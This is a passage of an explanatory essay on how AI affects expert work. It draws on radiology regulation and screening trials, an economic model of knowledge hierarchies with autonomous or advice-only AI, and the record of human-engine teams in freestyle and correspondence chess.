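The FDA requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a physician. The maker of an assistive tool must show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the maker must also show that the software rejects any image outside its competence. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools to pass, looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

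Payment rules and insurance are also obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid (the latter is the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Malpractice insurers often don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion." Works in Progress explains that insurers fear a faulty algorithm more than a careless doctor because the algorithm can harm many patients before anyone notices.

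Unlike the other explanations, these rules would still apply if AI could do everything a radiologist does. But a physician could then approve a correct report in seconds, so the rules would preserve the need for a signature more than the radiologist's work. The rules can also change. The maker of IDx-DR already promises to compensate clinics for the system's errors if they use it as approved. Garicano thought this kind of arrangement would be necessary before AI could take responsibility for a result.

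### The second reader in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best evidence of AI replacing radiologists' readings. In European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

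*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, a good measure of what screening misses, were 12 percent less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI did no harm on this measure than that it helped.

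Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in reading workload, according to the cancer news service ecancer. This reduced the average from two readings per woman to about 1.1. AI had removed most of the second readings, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A cut of more than half would have left some women's images to the software alone. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, there is no second reading to remove.

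US clinics adopted an earlier generation of detection software after 1998, and by 2010 they were using it to help read about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. A study of 43 clinics, described by Works in Progress, found that the seven that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

### Normal X-rays with no radiologist

Normal images are the easiest to leave entirely to AI because there are no abnormalities to describe. In 2022 the European Union cleared ChestLink, an AI tool that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal (*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*).

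Danish researchers then tested ChestLink on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, it flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal films. It missed 10 out of 1,100, only one of which had a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had flagged 72.3 percent, but the researchers warned against comparing the two figures. ChestLink was set to miss as few abnormal films as possible, so it cleared only 28 percent of the normal ones, while radiologists cleared 91.8 percent. The radiologists also did not routinely mention unimportant findings, which lowered their figure. ChestLink could have correctly handled 120 films, or 7.8 percent of the total, without a radiologist.

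In a second Danish study, researchers tested how far the threshold could be relaxed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that another commercial tool could correctly clear between 24.5 and 52.7 percent of unremarkable films while catching at least 98 percent of the rest. At the loosest setting, it would have reported about 410 of the 1,961 films as normal, and about 25 of those reports would have been wrong. Even so, it would have missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists had. But when the researchers set the AI to miss as many films as the radiologists did, its misses were more serious on average. The lead author, Louis Plesner, concluded that AI working alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care.

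More recent error rates come mostly from AI that writes full reports, a harder task than recognizing a normal film. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, told the society's meeting in December 2025 that in a study she had led, up to 20 percent of AI-generated reports contained unsupported statements. She expected developers to solve the problem very soon. Carey reports an example from another speaker, in which an AI-generated reading of a chest X-ray described an artificial hip.

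European regulators have since gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara says about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so this approach could eventually save far more readings than the Swedish one. But the public evidence for it is weaker, because the company's main study tested a different way of using the software.

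In the United States, regulators still expect a radiologist to be involved. The clearance for one chest X-ray tool, summarized by Innolitics, forbids using its output as the primary interpretation. The FDA recently loosened its guidance for some software, but software that analyses images directly is still a regulated device, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. Aidoc's First Read, one of the drafting systems that received breakthrough status in June, leaves final approval to the radiologist (Hall, 2026).

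### What the radiology societies object to

In a 2020 letter, the two main American radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that scanners and methods differ too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to make sure an algorithm kept working over time. They also said AI would have to take account of the patient's circumstances and detect findings nobody was looking for. They wanted supervised tools to be shown to work in wide use first.

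Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated the question at the December 2025 meeting. Warren Gefter again raised reliability, saying that autonomous AI would need continuous monitoring that does not exist. Saurabh Jha replied that most chest X-rays are no longer used for diagnosis. From a bedside film, doctors want to know whether the tubes are in place, whether the lungs look better or worse, and whether one has collapsed. Jha compared these films to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. According to Klenske's account in the society's daily bulletin, Jha also asked what the point of AI was if a radiologist had to check every film.

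Jha's argument works well for patients whose diagnosis is already known. It is less convincing for someone who arrives with an unexplained cough, because an unexpected finding may be the important one. The objection about differences between hospitals is somewhat weaker now that ChestLink has cleared similar shares of normal films at four hospitals, though all were in Denmark. Gefter conceded that AI does well at identifying normal chest X-rays. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the societies' letter suggests and mostly concerns abnormal films. In an impromptu poll, the audience guessed that wide-ranging autonomous reading of chest X-rays could be 20 years away.

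### Higher-level work or more of the same

If AI had moved radiologists up to higher-level work, they should now spend less of their time reading scans. In Britain, that share does not appear to have fallen. The Royal College of Radiologists puts it at 48 percent and says this matches earlier estimates. Radiologists do spend more time meeting with other specialists, up from about 4 hours a week in 2015 to 6.4, and this is higher-level work in that it helps decide a patient's treatment. But most departments say AI has not reduced their workload, so it is unlikely to have freed the time for those meetings. Reading has also become harder, as complex scans rose from 22 percent of all scans in 2019 to 28 percent.

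American radiologists have become more specialized. Interventional work, meaning procedures guided by imaging, is the part of their job that is hardest to automate. The share who did none of it rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, while the share who mainly did it rose only from about 8 percent to 9 percent, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

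Individual radiologists have moved up in the way the argument describes. Theodora Potretzke, a kidney specialist at the Mayo Clinic, used to measure kidneys largely by hand. She helped design software that now measures them instantly, saving her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She told Lohr that she still does the interpretation herself. Jha expects the whole profession to move to quality control, but Knowable Magazine cites a study in which wrong AI predictions sharply reduced the accuracy of even experienced radiologists.

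For most radiologists, though, the past decade brought more scans to read, and harder ones. AI that clears normal films would make the remaining scans harder still on average, and would also take away simple cases on which trainees learn. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, because theirs was supposed to be one of the first jobs to go, and is encouraged that the job has survived. Its survival is good news for occupations facing tools as narrow as the ones radiologists have worked with, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that can read the whole scan, write the report and answer the surgeon's questions.

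## What happens when AI reaches the top of a hierarchy

Most radiology AI has worked at a level below the radiologist, who deals with whatever the software can't. AI that could also answer the surgeon's questions would work at the radiologist's level. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025, Journal of Political Economy) models both situations. In the model, people move up when AI can do what ordinary workers do, and move down when it can do what the experts above them do.

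### Workers, solvers and exceptions

The model builds on work that Luis Garicano, one of the economists behind *Messy Jobs*, began in 2000. Garicano explained hierarchies as a way of saving experts' time. Much know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't write it down, so nobody knows who can solve a problem until someone tries. Firms therefore let less knowledgeable people (workers) try first and pass the exceptions up to more knowledgeable people (solvers). Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Real firms fit the theory reasonably well. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) cites research showing that firms add levels as they grow and that pay rises with each level.

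In Ide and Talamàs's version, a person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve. Each worker takes on one project and meets one problem, and solving it produces one unit of output. A worker who gets stuck asks a solver, which costs the solver h units of time whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so a solver has time for n workers, where:

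h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose h is 0.5 and the workers' knowledge is 0.6. Each worker gets stuck 40 percent of the time and takes up a fifth of the solver's day, so n is 5. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team completes 90 percent of its five projects and produces 4.5 units. Working separately, the same six people would produce 3.9.

Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems, and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI agents can work on projects as well as advise people, so they can be workers or solvers, or work alone.

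### Which way people move

If AI knows about as much as a typical worker, firms can rent it to do routine work, and human workers' wages fall. Cheaper labor, both human and AI, makes it profitable to set up more teams. Every team needs a problem solver, and there aren't enough existing ones, so the most knowledgeable workers move up into that role, as the move-up argument predicts.

If AI knows about as much as a typical solver, help with hard problems becomes cheap instead. Firms again set up more teams, but are now short of people to do the projects. The least knowledgeable solvers, who were only slightly better suited to solving than to routine work, now earn more by moving down. These two results are Proposition 3 of the paper.

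AI can substantially change the share of people who are solvers. In the paper's main example, people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5. Solving the model's equations for that case shows that before AI arrives, the 24 percent of people with knowledge above 0.76 are solvers. AI with knowledge of 0.425 lowers that threshold to 0.53, which raises the share of solvers to 47 percent. AI with knowledge of 0.85 raises the threshold to 0.85, which reduces the share to 15 percent.

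Moving up does not guarantee better pay, even in the favourable case. About a third of the people who become solvers when AI is at 0.425 earn less than they did as workers. Firms used to pay them well because, as the best workers available, they seldom needed a solver's time, but AI made that less valuable.

People who stay in routine work also get worse help, because the best problem solvers switch to supervising AI. Ide and Talamàs cite anecdotal evidence for these changes from two professions. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who work on mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and let junior lawyers do more legal analysis and client work. In investment banks, researchers found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did tasks that used to involve the analysts. Both findings fit the model, but neither measures how many people moved up or how their pay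 changed.

Whether AI moves people up or down also depends on the country. Where people know more or communicate more easily, it takes more knowledge to become a problem solver. The same AI system could therefore move people up into problem solving in a rich country and down into routine work in a poor one.

### What supervising AI pays

Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant, in the sense that there are more AI agents than people have time to work with. Some agents must then work alone, and competition sets the rent for every agent at what it produces alone, which equals its knowledge, z. A person with knowledge s who supervises n agents produces n × s and pays n × z in rent. What is left is the person's pay:

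pay = n × (s − z) = (s − z) / (h × (1 − z))

The table shows the result for someone whose knowledge is 0.9, with h at 0.5.

| AI's knowledge | AI workers supervised | Team's output | Rent for the AI | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 0.67 |

As AI's knowledge rises from 0.6 to 0.85, she supervises nearly three times as many agents and her team's output nearly triples, but her pay falls by more than half because better AI passes only harder problems up to her. With h at 0.5, she has time for two problems a day. She can solve three-quarters of the problems she gets from AI at 0.6, but only a third of those from AI at 0.85. Once AI's knowledge exceeds about 0.82, she would earn less supervising it than the 0.9 she could produce alone.

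She does better supervising people than working alone. These people know less than the AI, so they send her more problems that she can solve. In the paper's main example, she would earn about 1.13 as their supervisor when AI is at 0.8 and 1.03 when it is at 0.85, compared with 1.14 before AI. Her pay jumps when basic AI arrives and then declines as AI improves, reaching 0.9 when AI knows as much as she does.

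### Autonomous AI and advice-only AI

A company or a regulator might allow AI to advise people but not to carry out projects. In the model, AI is then only a solver. Compute is still abundant, but any AI agent that isn't advising someone sits idle, so competition drives the rent on compute to zero. A worker who relies on the AI gets its help for free and earns the AI's full success rate.

The table compares the two kinds of AI in the same example. The figures follow from the model's equations.

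| | Share of people who are solvers | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Autonomous, at 0.425 | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Autonomous, at 0.85 | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Advice-only, at 0.425 | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Advice-only, at 0.85 | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

In this model, autonomous AI always helps the most knowledgeable people because it gives them a cheap workforce. It helps the least knowledgeable only if it is good enough to be useful as a solver, which in this example requires a knowledge level above about 0.71. In either case, people whose knowledge is close to the AI's earn less. With autonomous AI at 0.85, everyone between about 0.63 and 0.95 earns less than before, including about three-quarters of the former solvers.

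*Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Talamàs, explains that AI that can only give advice is most valuable to the least knowledgeable people, because they get stuck often. The most knowledgeable people do worse than they would under autonomous AI, because advice-only AI does no routine work for them and competes with them as an adviser.

Limiting AI's autonomy lowers total output because the compute for agents that could have completed projects by themselves sits idle. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off for regulators between more output and less inequality. According to Balsinde, the owners of compute bear the loss. That is true in the example when AI is at 0.85, where average pay is 0.87 with the limit and 0.71 without it. When AI is at 0.425, people as a group lose too, because average pay is 0.70 with the limit and 0.76 without it. On these figures, the economic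 case for limiting AI to advice gets stronger as AI improves.

Restricting AI to advice would keep people employed on projects, but not at the top of the hierarchy. Advice is the solver's job, so advice-only AI reduces the number of human solvers at both levels in the table, and at 0.85 it leaves hardly any. In this model, restricting AI to an advisory role so that people keep making the difficult decisions would have roughly the opposite effect.

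Ide and Talamàs argue that the difference in autonomy could explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. In experiments with AI assistants, the least skilled workers usually gain most. At one large company's customer support centre, for example, an assistant made less skilled staff much more productive but had little effect on experienced staff. By contrast, a study of job advertisements found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, openings for office jobs requiring little knowledge fell while openings for executives rose.

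The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. ChatGPT could do little work unaided in its first year, so it is a poor example of autonomous AI, and firms change their hiring plans for many other reasons. In a November 2025 presentation, Ide and Talamàs called on researchers to measure an AI system's "action quotient" as well as its intelligence, so that studies could account for autonomy. Most real systems are partly autonomous. Legal AI, for instance, can review documents without a lawyer but can't argue a case in court.

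### When AI is not all alike

In the model, everyone who rents compute runs the best AI system available, so there is only one. A firm then has no reason to use AI at both levels, because an AI solver would get stuck on the same problems as an AI worker. This protects human solvers, since only a person can solve the problems that an AI worker sends to the level above.

Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that weaker AI can remain in use alongside stronger AI if it uses much less compute, and AI companies do sell small, cheap models next to their best ones. A firm could have the cheap model try each problem first, pass the ones it fails to the expensive model, and give people only the problems that neither model solved.

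The model also limits firms to two levels, although the authors find that many of their results hold with more levels. Banerjee and Singh model hierarchies of any depth and find that AI makes firms flatter, with middle managers particularly exposed. Their result relies on the assumption that more skilled AI never adds more to costs than more skilled people do.

Supervision depends even more on the model's assumption that workers and AI agents always know when they are stuck. If an agent could give a wrong answer without noticing, the supervisor would have to check every project. At half a unit of time per check, she could supervise only two agents, however good they were. A supervisor with knowledge of 0.9 and two agents at 0.6 would produce 1.8 units and pay 1.2 in rent, leaving 0.6, which is less than she could earn alone. This calculation assumes she catches every mistake she can correct.

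### When work runs out

Nobody is unemployed in the main version of the model, because there are always more projects than people and AI agents can take on. Someone who knows much less than the AI still contributes by taking on one more project, so a solver who moves down always finds routine work.

In an extension of their model, Ide and Talamàs assume compute is so abundant that AI agents could take on every project. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and only people who know more still have work, solving the problems it can't. If knowledge were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the AI's level were 0.85, 85 percent of people would be out of work.

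Neither version describes a real economy well, because customers don't want unlimited amounts of anything at a fixed price, but they do find new things to buy. The extension does show how much the reassuring result depends on the assumption about demand. People keep a place in the hierarchy because there is always another project, which has little to do with whether they are better than AI at any part of the work.

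### When AI matches the best person

The most knowledgeable person in the example earns 2.00 with autonomous AI at either level. That person can solve every problem, including those the AI passes up to them, so the pay formula reduces to 1/h regardless of the AI's knowledge level and would still give 2.00 with AI at 0.99.

If AI reaches 1, it passes up nothing. The most knowledgeable people then become perfect substitutes for an AI agent, which rents for 1.00, and their pay falls from 2.00 to 1.00. Ide and Talamàs exclude this case from their main results because of the sudden drop, and confirm in an appendix that the most knowledgeable people lose from such an AI. (What happens to wages in general when AI can do all work is a separate question.)

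This drop is sudden partly because of the assumption that somebody can solve everything. For anyone else, pay falls gradually as AI approaches their level. Someone at 0.99 would earn 1.87 for supervising AI at 0.85, 1.60 at 0.95 and 1.00 at 0.98. But fewer people remain above the AI as it improves, so the finding that the most knowledgeable always gain applies to a group that becomes very small.

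The model also holds everyone's knowledge fixed, so it leaves out the possibilities that people learn more to stay ahead of AI or lose the chance to learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) covers the second possibility, in which AI removes junior jobs where people would have picked up tacit knowledge.

### When people and AI are strong at different things

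The assumption that knowledge has one dimension is the least realistic. It implies that a person who knows less than an AI system overall can't solve any problem that the AI can't. Real AI systems are much better than people at some things and worse at others. Ide and Talamàs (2026) therefore give knowledge two dimensions in *The Turing Valley*. AI is stronger in one and people are stronger in the other, and solving a problem requires enough of both. For example, a lawyer might need to know thousands of past cases, where AI is stronger, and to judge how a particular client will react, where she is stronger.

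AI again tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve up to a person. This time a passed-up problem takes her as long as a new one (in effect, h is 1), so AI saves her no time. Her pay equals the probability that she solves a problem given that the AI has failed. She gains from working with AI only if she is more likely to solve the problems it fails on than problems picked at random.

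When AI improves in the dimension where it is already strong, pay rises for the person who handles the problems it can't solve. She lacked the knowledge to solve the problems it newly solves, so she no longer wastes time on them. For example, a system that finds every relevant precedent would send a lawyer fewer legal questions she can't answer and a higher proportion of cases that depend on the client.

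When AI improves in its weak dimension, it takes over some problems she used to solve and some she used to fail at. Her pay can go either way. The paper's appendix contains an example that becomes the following, per 1,000 problems, with one convenient choice of numbers:

| | AI solves | AI passes up | Person solves | Person's success rate (her pay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 600 | 200 | 33.3% |
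| After improvement A | 704 | 296 | 104 | 35.1% |
| After improvement B | 696 | 304 | 96 | 31.6% |

The two improvements are almost the same size. With improvement A, the AI learns to solve 96 problems that she could solve and 208 that she couldn't, and her pay rises. With improvement B, the numbers are 104 and 192, and her pay falls. Working alone, she would solve 30 percent of problems, so the benefit of working with AI is small in all three cases.

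The result also depends on whether people and AI can combine what they know. In the table they can't, so a person has to solve a passed-up problem alone. If they could combine their knowledge perfectly, the lawyer could use the AI's search of past cases with her own sense of the client to solve problems that neither could solve alone. She would earn more at any given level of AI. But every improvement in the AI's weak dimension would lower her pay, because the AI would newly solve only problems that the two of them had already been solving together.

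Ide and Talamàs suspect that combining knowledge is still difficult, and quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI tools have been bad at making partial progress on a problem. This is one expert's impression of AI in mathematics, and it may not apply to a lawyer who can question an AI system about each step of its work.

*The Turing Valley* gives the move-up argument some support that the earlier model doesn't. People can become more valuable as AI gets better at the things they are best at, even though fewer problems need them. But employment can still fall while pay rises. With improvement A, the AI passes up only 296 problems in every 1,000 instead of 600. If the number of problems stayed the same, firms would need about half as many people to handle them. The model avoids this by assuming that abundant compute takes on enough additional problems to fill everyone's time.

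The benefit also lasts only while people remain stronger than AI in one dimension. If AI overtook them there too, they couldn't solve any problems it passed up to them, and they would add nothing by working with it.

The paper also affects how to read experiments that compare people working with AI to AI working alone. With improvement A, the person's contribution to the overall success rate falls from 20 percentage points to about 10, while her pay goes up. Ide and Talamàs apply this to a study by Merali (2025), in which more than five hundred professionals worked with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better alone, but the results of people using them improved much less, so the gap narrowed. A narrower gap does not prove that people's work is losing value, because its value also depends on how often AI fails without them. If the gap closed completely, the person's contribution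 and the pay for working with the AI would both be zero.

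## Chess: how long a person improved on the engine

A person who works alongside AI adds something only if the two together do better than the AI alone. Chess has an unusually long record on this question because strong players have been teaming up with chess programs, called engines, since 1998. For about a decade, the best human-machine teams seem to have played better than engines alone, but an analysis of a 2014 tournament found no such advantage. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines for months on a single game, almost every game in the world championship finals is now a draw.

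### From Deep Blue to freestyle

On May 11, 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Kasparov thought that people and computers were each strong where the other was weak, so he proposed that they play as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian player Veselin Topalov each had a PC to consult during their games, a format they called Advanced Chess.

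In a February 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls a match against Topalov in which both players used computers. He writes that the computer kept them from making tactical blunders and let them concentrate on strategy. This is the move-up argument applied to chess, with the machine calculating and the person planning. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before the match, but with computers they finished 3–3. He explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

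The next step was freestyle chess, in which people and computers could compete in any combination. The website Playchess hosted eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Players called a human-machine team a centaur, a word that Dario Amodei has since used for people who write software with AI.

In the first tournament, teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the surprise winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

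A chess player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Playing alone, Cramton could have expected to score less than 1 percent against a player rated 2600.

Kasparov concluded that process had mattered more than chess skill or computing power. The amateurs were better at getting their computers to look deeply into a position, and in his words, "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong human with a machine and a worse process. A four-game final is weak evidence for this. Krakowski and colleagues provide better evidence, described in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). Krakowski's team compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no relationship between the two.

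### What the person did

People in these teams chose the openings, compared the engines' suggestions, and decided which lines the engines should examine more deeply. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) cites accounts that the best teams ran several programs and looked for moves that fitted their own plans, instead of simply playing the first move that any program recommended.

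*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) gives a more detailed account from correspondence chess. As White, Edwards chose openings that lock the pawns in place, because engines were weak at long-term planning in such positions. He avoided openings with long forced sequences, which would let an opponent's engine find a clear path to a draw.

Directing the search mattered most in a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had prepared a bishop move that engines rated as losing a piece, even after running for days. But four moves later, White could sacrifice the bishop and win by force. When Edwards moved the pieces forward to that point and restarted the engine, it confirmed the win. He suspects that engines cut short their search of lines that look hopeless early. He knew to examine this line further partly because he had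 written a book about that sacrifice.

A person could therefore help without calculating better than the engine, but all of this help was planning and reviewing. The rules of chess fix the aim, so nobody on a freestyle team had to choose one.

### How much the person added

Regan and colleagues rated the teams by the quality of their moves. They used 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments in 2007 and 2008, and 84 games that seven of the strongest engines played alone in the same period. A slightly newer engine, Rybka 3, evaluated all the reasonable moves in each position. A statistical model then converted the players' choices into a rating.

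| Players | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

A lead of 121 rating points would give the teams a score of about 67 percent in a match against the engines. But the engines' games tended to run much longer, and leaving out everything after move 60 reduces the lead to 56 points, or a score of about 58 percent. That smaller lead is probably real, but it is less than three standard errors.

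The person may not deserve credit for all of the improvement, because freestyle teams could use several machines at once while the engines ran on ordinary four-core computers. On the other hand, the engines had more time for their games.

Regan's larger study, the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, gave mixed results. It compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines in the same years, using another engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. The first measure may overstate their strength, because Regan and colleagues found that people steered games toward positions with only one good move, where any strong player is likely to choose the same move as Stockfish.

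In a 2007 tournament, people competed against an engine that ran on 32 processors and played on its own. The engine came first in a qualifying round (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*) but sixth of ten in the final, which a married couple, Vasik and Iweta Rajlich, won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The best teams could still beat a computer much more powerful than their own, but most of the field could not count on doing so.

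By 2013, engines alone were playing about as well as the freestyle teams of 2007–08. This doesn't show that people had stopped helping, since a team in 2013 would have had the newer engines too. A freestyle tournament held between February and April 2014 allowed a more direct comparison. In a preliminary analysis, Regan and colleagues found that people still made the games more forcing, but did not find the improvement in overall quality over engines alone that the earlier teams had shown.

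### A weak partner and a strong one

A weaker player may still notice things that a stronger one misses. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with two programs. Maia, which had learned to imitate people from records of their games and played like a strong amateur, stood in for the person. Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself, stood in for the machine. When they suggested different moves, a "manager" picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

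In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong, with Maia scoring 40 percent alone and Leela 35 percent. With a stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored between 48 and 50 percent, and making that manager much better at chess hardly helped. With a manager trained on game results to recognize which partner to trust in each position, the team scored 54 percent, even though the manager wasn't given the partners' suggested moves. The partners' different strengths were therefore useful, and knowing when to trust each one helped more than extra skill at chess.

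Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela, against a stronger opponent each time. Both managers still improved on Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the two more unequal teams.

Only an "oracle" continued to gain. It played out both suggestions against the actual opponent, then went back and chose the one that ended better. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its success as a sign that a much weaker partner can still make valuable contributions, but that these are rare and hard to recognize. This probably gives the weaker partner too much credit, because someone who can see how the game will end gains from having a second option even if the partner has no special insight.

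The experiment involved no people, who can do more than suggest a move. Edwards, for example, could tell an engine to look again. But the managers were also programs, so even where choosing between partners helped, the choice did not require a person. Weighing one engine against another had been the centaur's job, but Shoresh and Loewenstein also mention work by Zahavy and colleagues, who combined several different chess programs into a team to solve problems that strong engines find difficult.

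Chess engines are now much stronger than people. ChessBase's *The adventure of chess programming (3)* says the leading engines of several years ago were rated around 3500, at least 700 points above the best people. A person rated 700 points below an engine could expect to score about 2 percent of the available points against it.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

If people could still improve on engines anywhere, correspondence chess would be a likely place. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, and people have far more time to contribute because a championship final takes years. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals.

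| Final | Years | Games that ended in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 13th | 1989–98 | 49% |
| 22nd | 2007–10 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 28th | 2013–17 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |

Draws had become more common before engines were much help. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards recalls finishing with nine more wins than losses to win a tournament in 1996, when the engines available to the public were still too weak to affect play much. The share of draws has risen faster since then.

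The 32nd final, which Edwards won, is less of an exception than it looks, because one player lost 13 games in it. Only 4 of the 120 games among the other sixteen players had a winner. Edwards tied on points with three others and took the title on a tiebreak. He had two wins, one of which he attributes to a clerical error.

For the next final, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins followed the sudden death of a competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who shared the title were those whose games against Dronov had not already ended in draws when he died.

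The 34th final began in December 2024. In a report dated August 23, 2026, the federation's commissioner wrote that 54 percent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). With 15 players meeting each other once, that is about 57 games.

### What the draws can prove

If people added nothing and everyone ran the same engine, nearly all the games would probably be draws. Engine enthusiasts tend to take the results as a sign that this is happening. After the first 55 draws of the 33rd final, Uski (2023) joked in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing.

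But the games would also end in draws if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and the players have become good enough to achieve it. Chess players have long believed that perfect play does lead to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, who wrote in the nineteenth century that all experts conceded the point. Two careful adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, so nobody can tell from their results which of them understands the game better. Similarly, a correspondence player could be finding better moves than the engine without ever winning because of them.

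Comparing a team with its own engine doesn't settle the question either. A person who can copy the engine's moves will do worse than the engine only by wrongly overruling it or making a slip, so matching it proves very little. A more useful test is whether the person adds anything that more computing would not. An employer likewise chooses between paying for someone's time and paying for more compute.

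There is some evidence that computing power matters. Edwards owns two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he says Russian players finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept them from getting comparable machines. He also insists that running Stockfish on a laptop is not enough to draw against top players, and that these players are so hard to beat because of the effort they put in. He may be right, but a player with a laptop lacks both Edwards's computing power and his skill, so a loss to him would not show which of the two mattered.

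Edwards's best examples of human ideas come from games that began between 2014 and 2017. He writes that newer engines based on neural networks changed everything, and that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring behind locked pawns. He tried this in the 32nd final. After 37 moves of preparation, he believed he could force a decisive advance, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried another plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

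A fairer test would start from unbalanced positions, where better play is more likely to affect the result. The federation has tried a tournament with preset openings of the kind used in engine competitions, according to a contributor to Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. The test would also need to include engines playing alone on equally powerful computers, to isolate the person's contribution.

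### Chess as a lesson for other work

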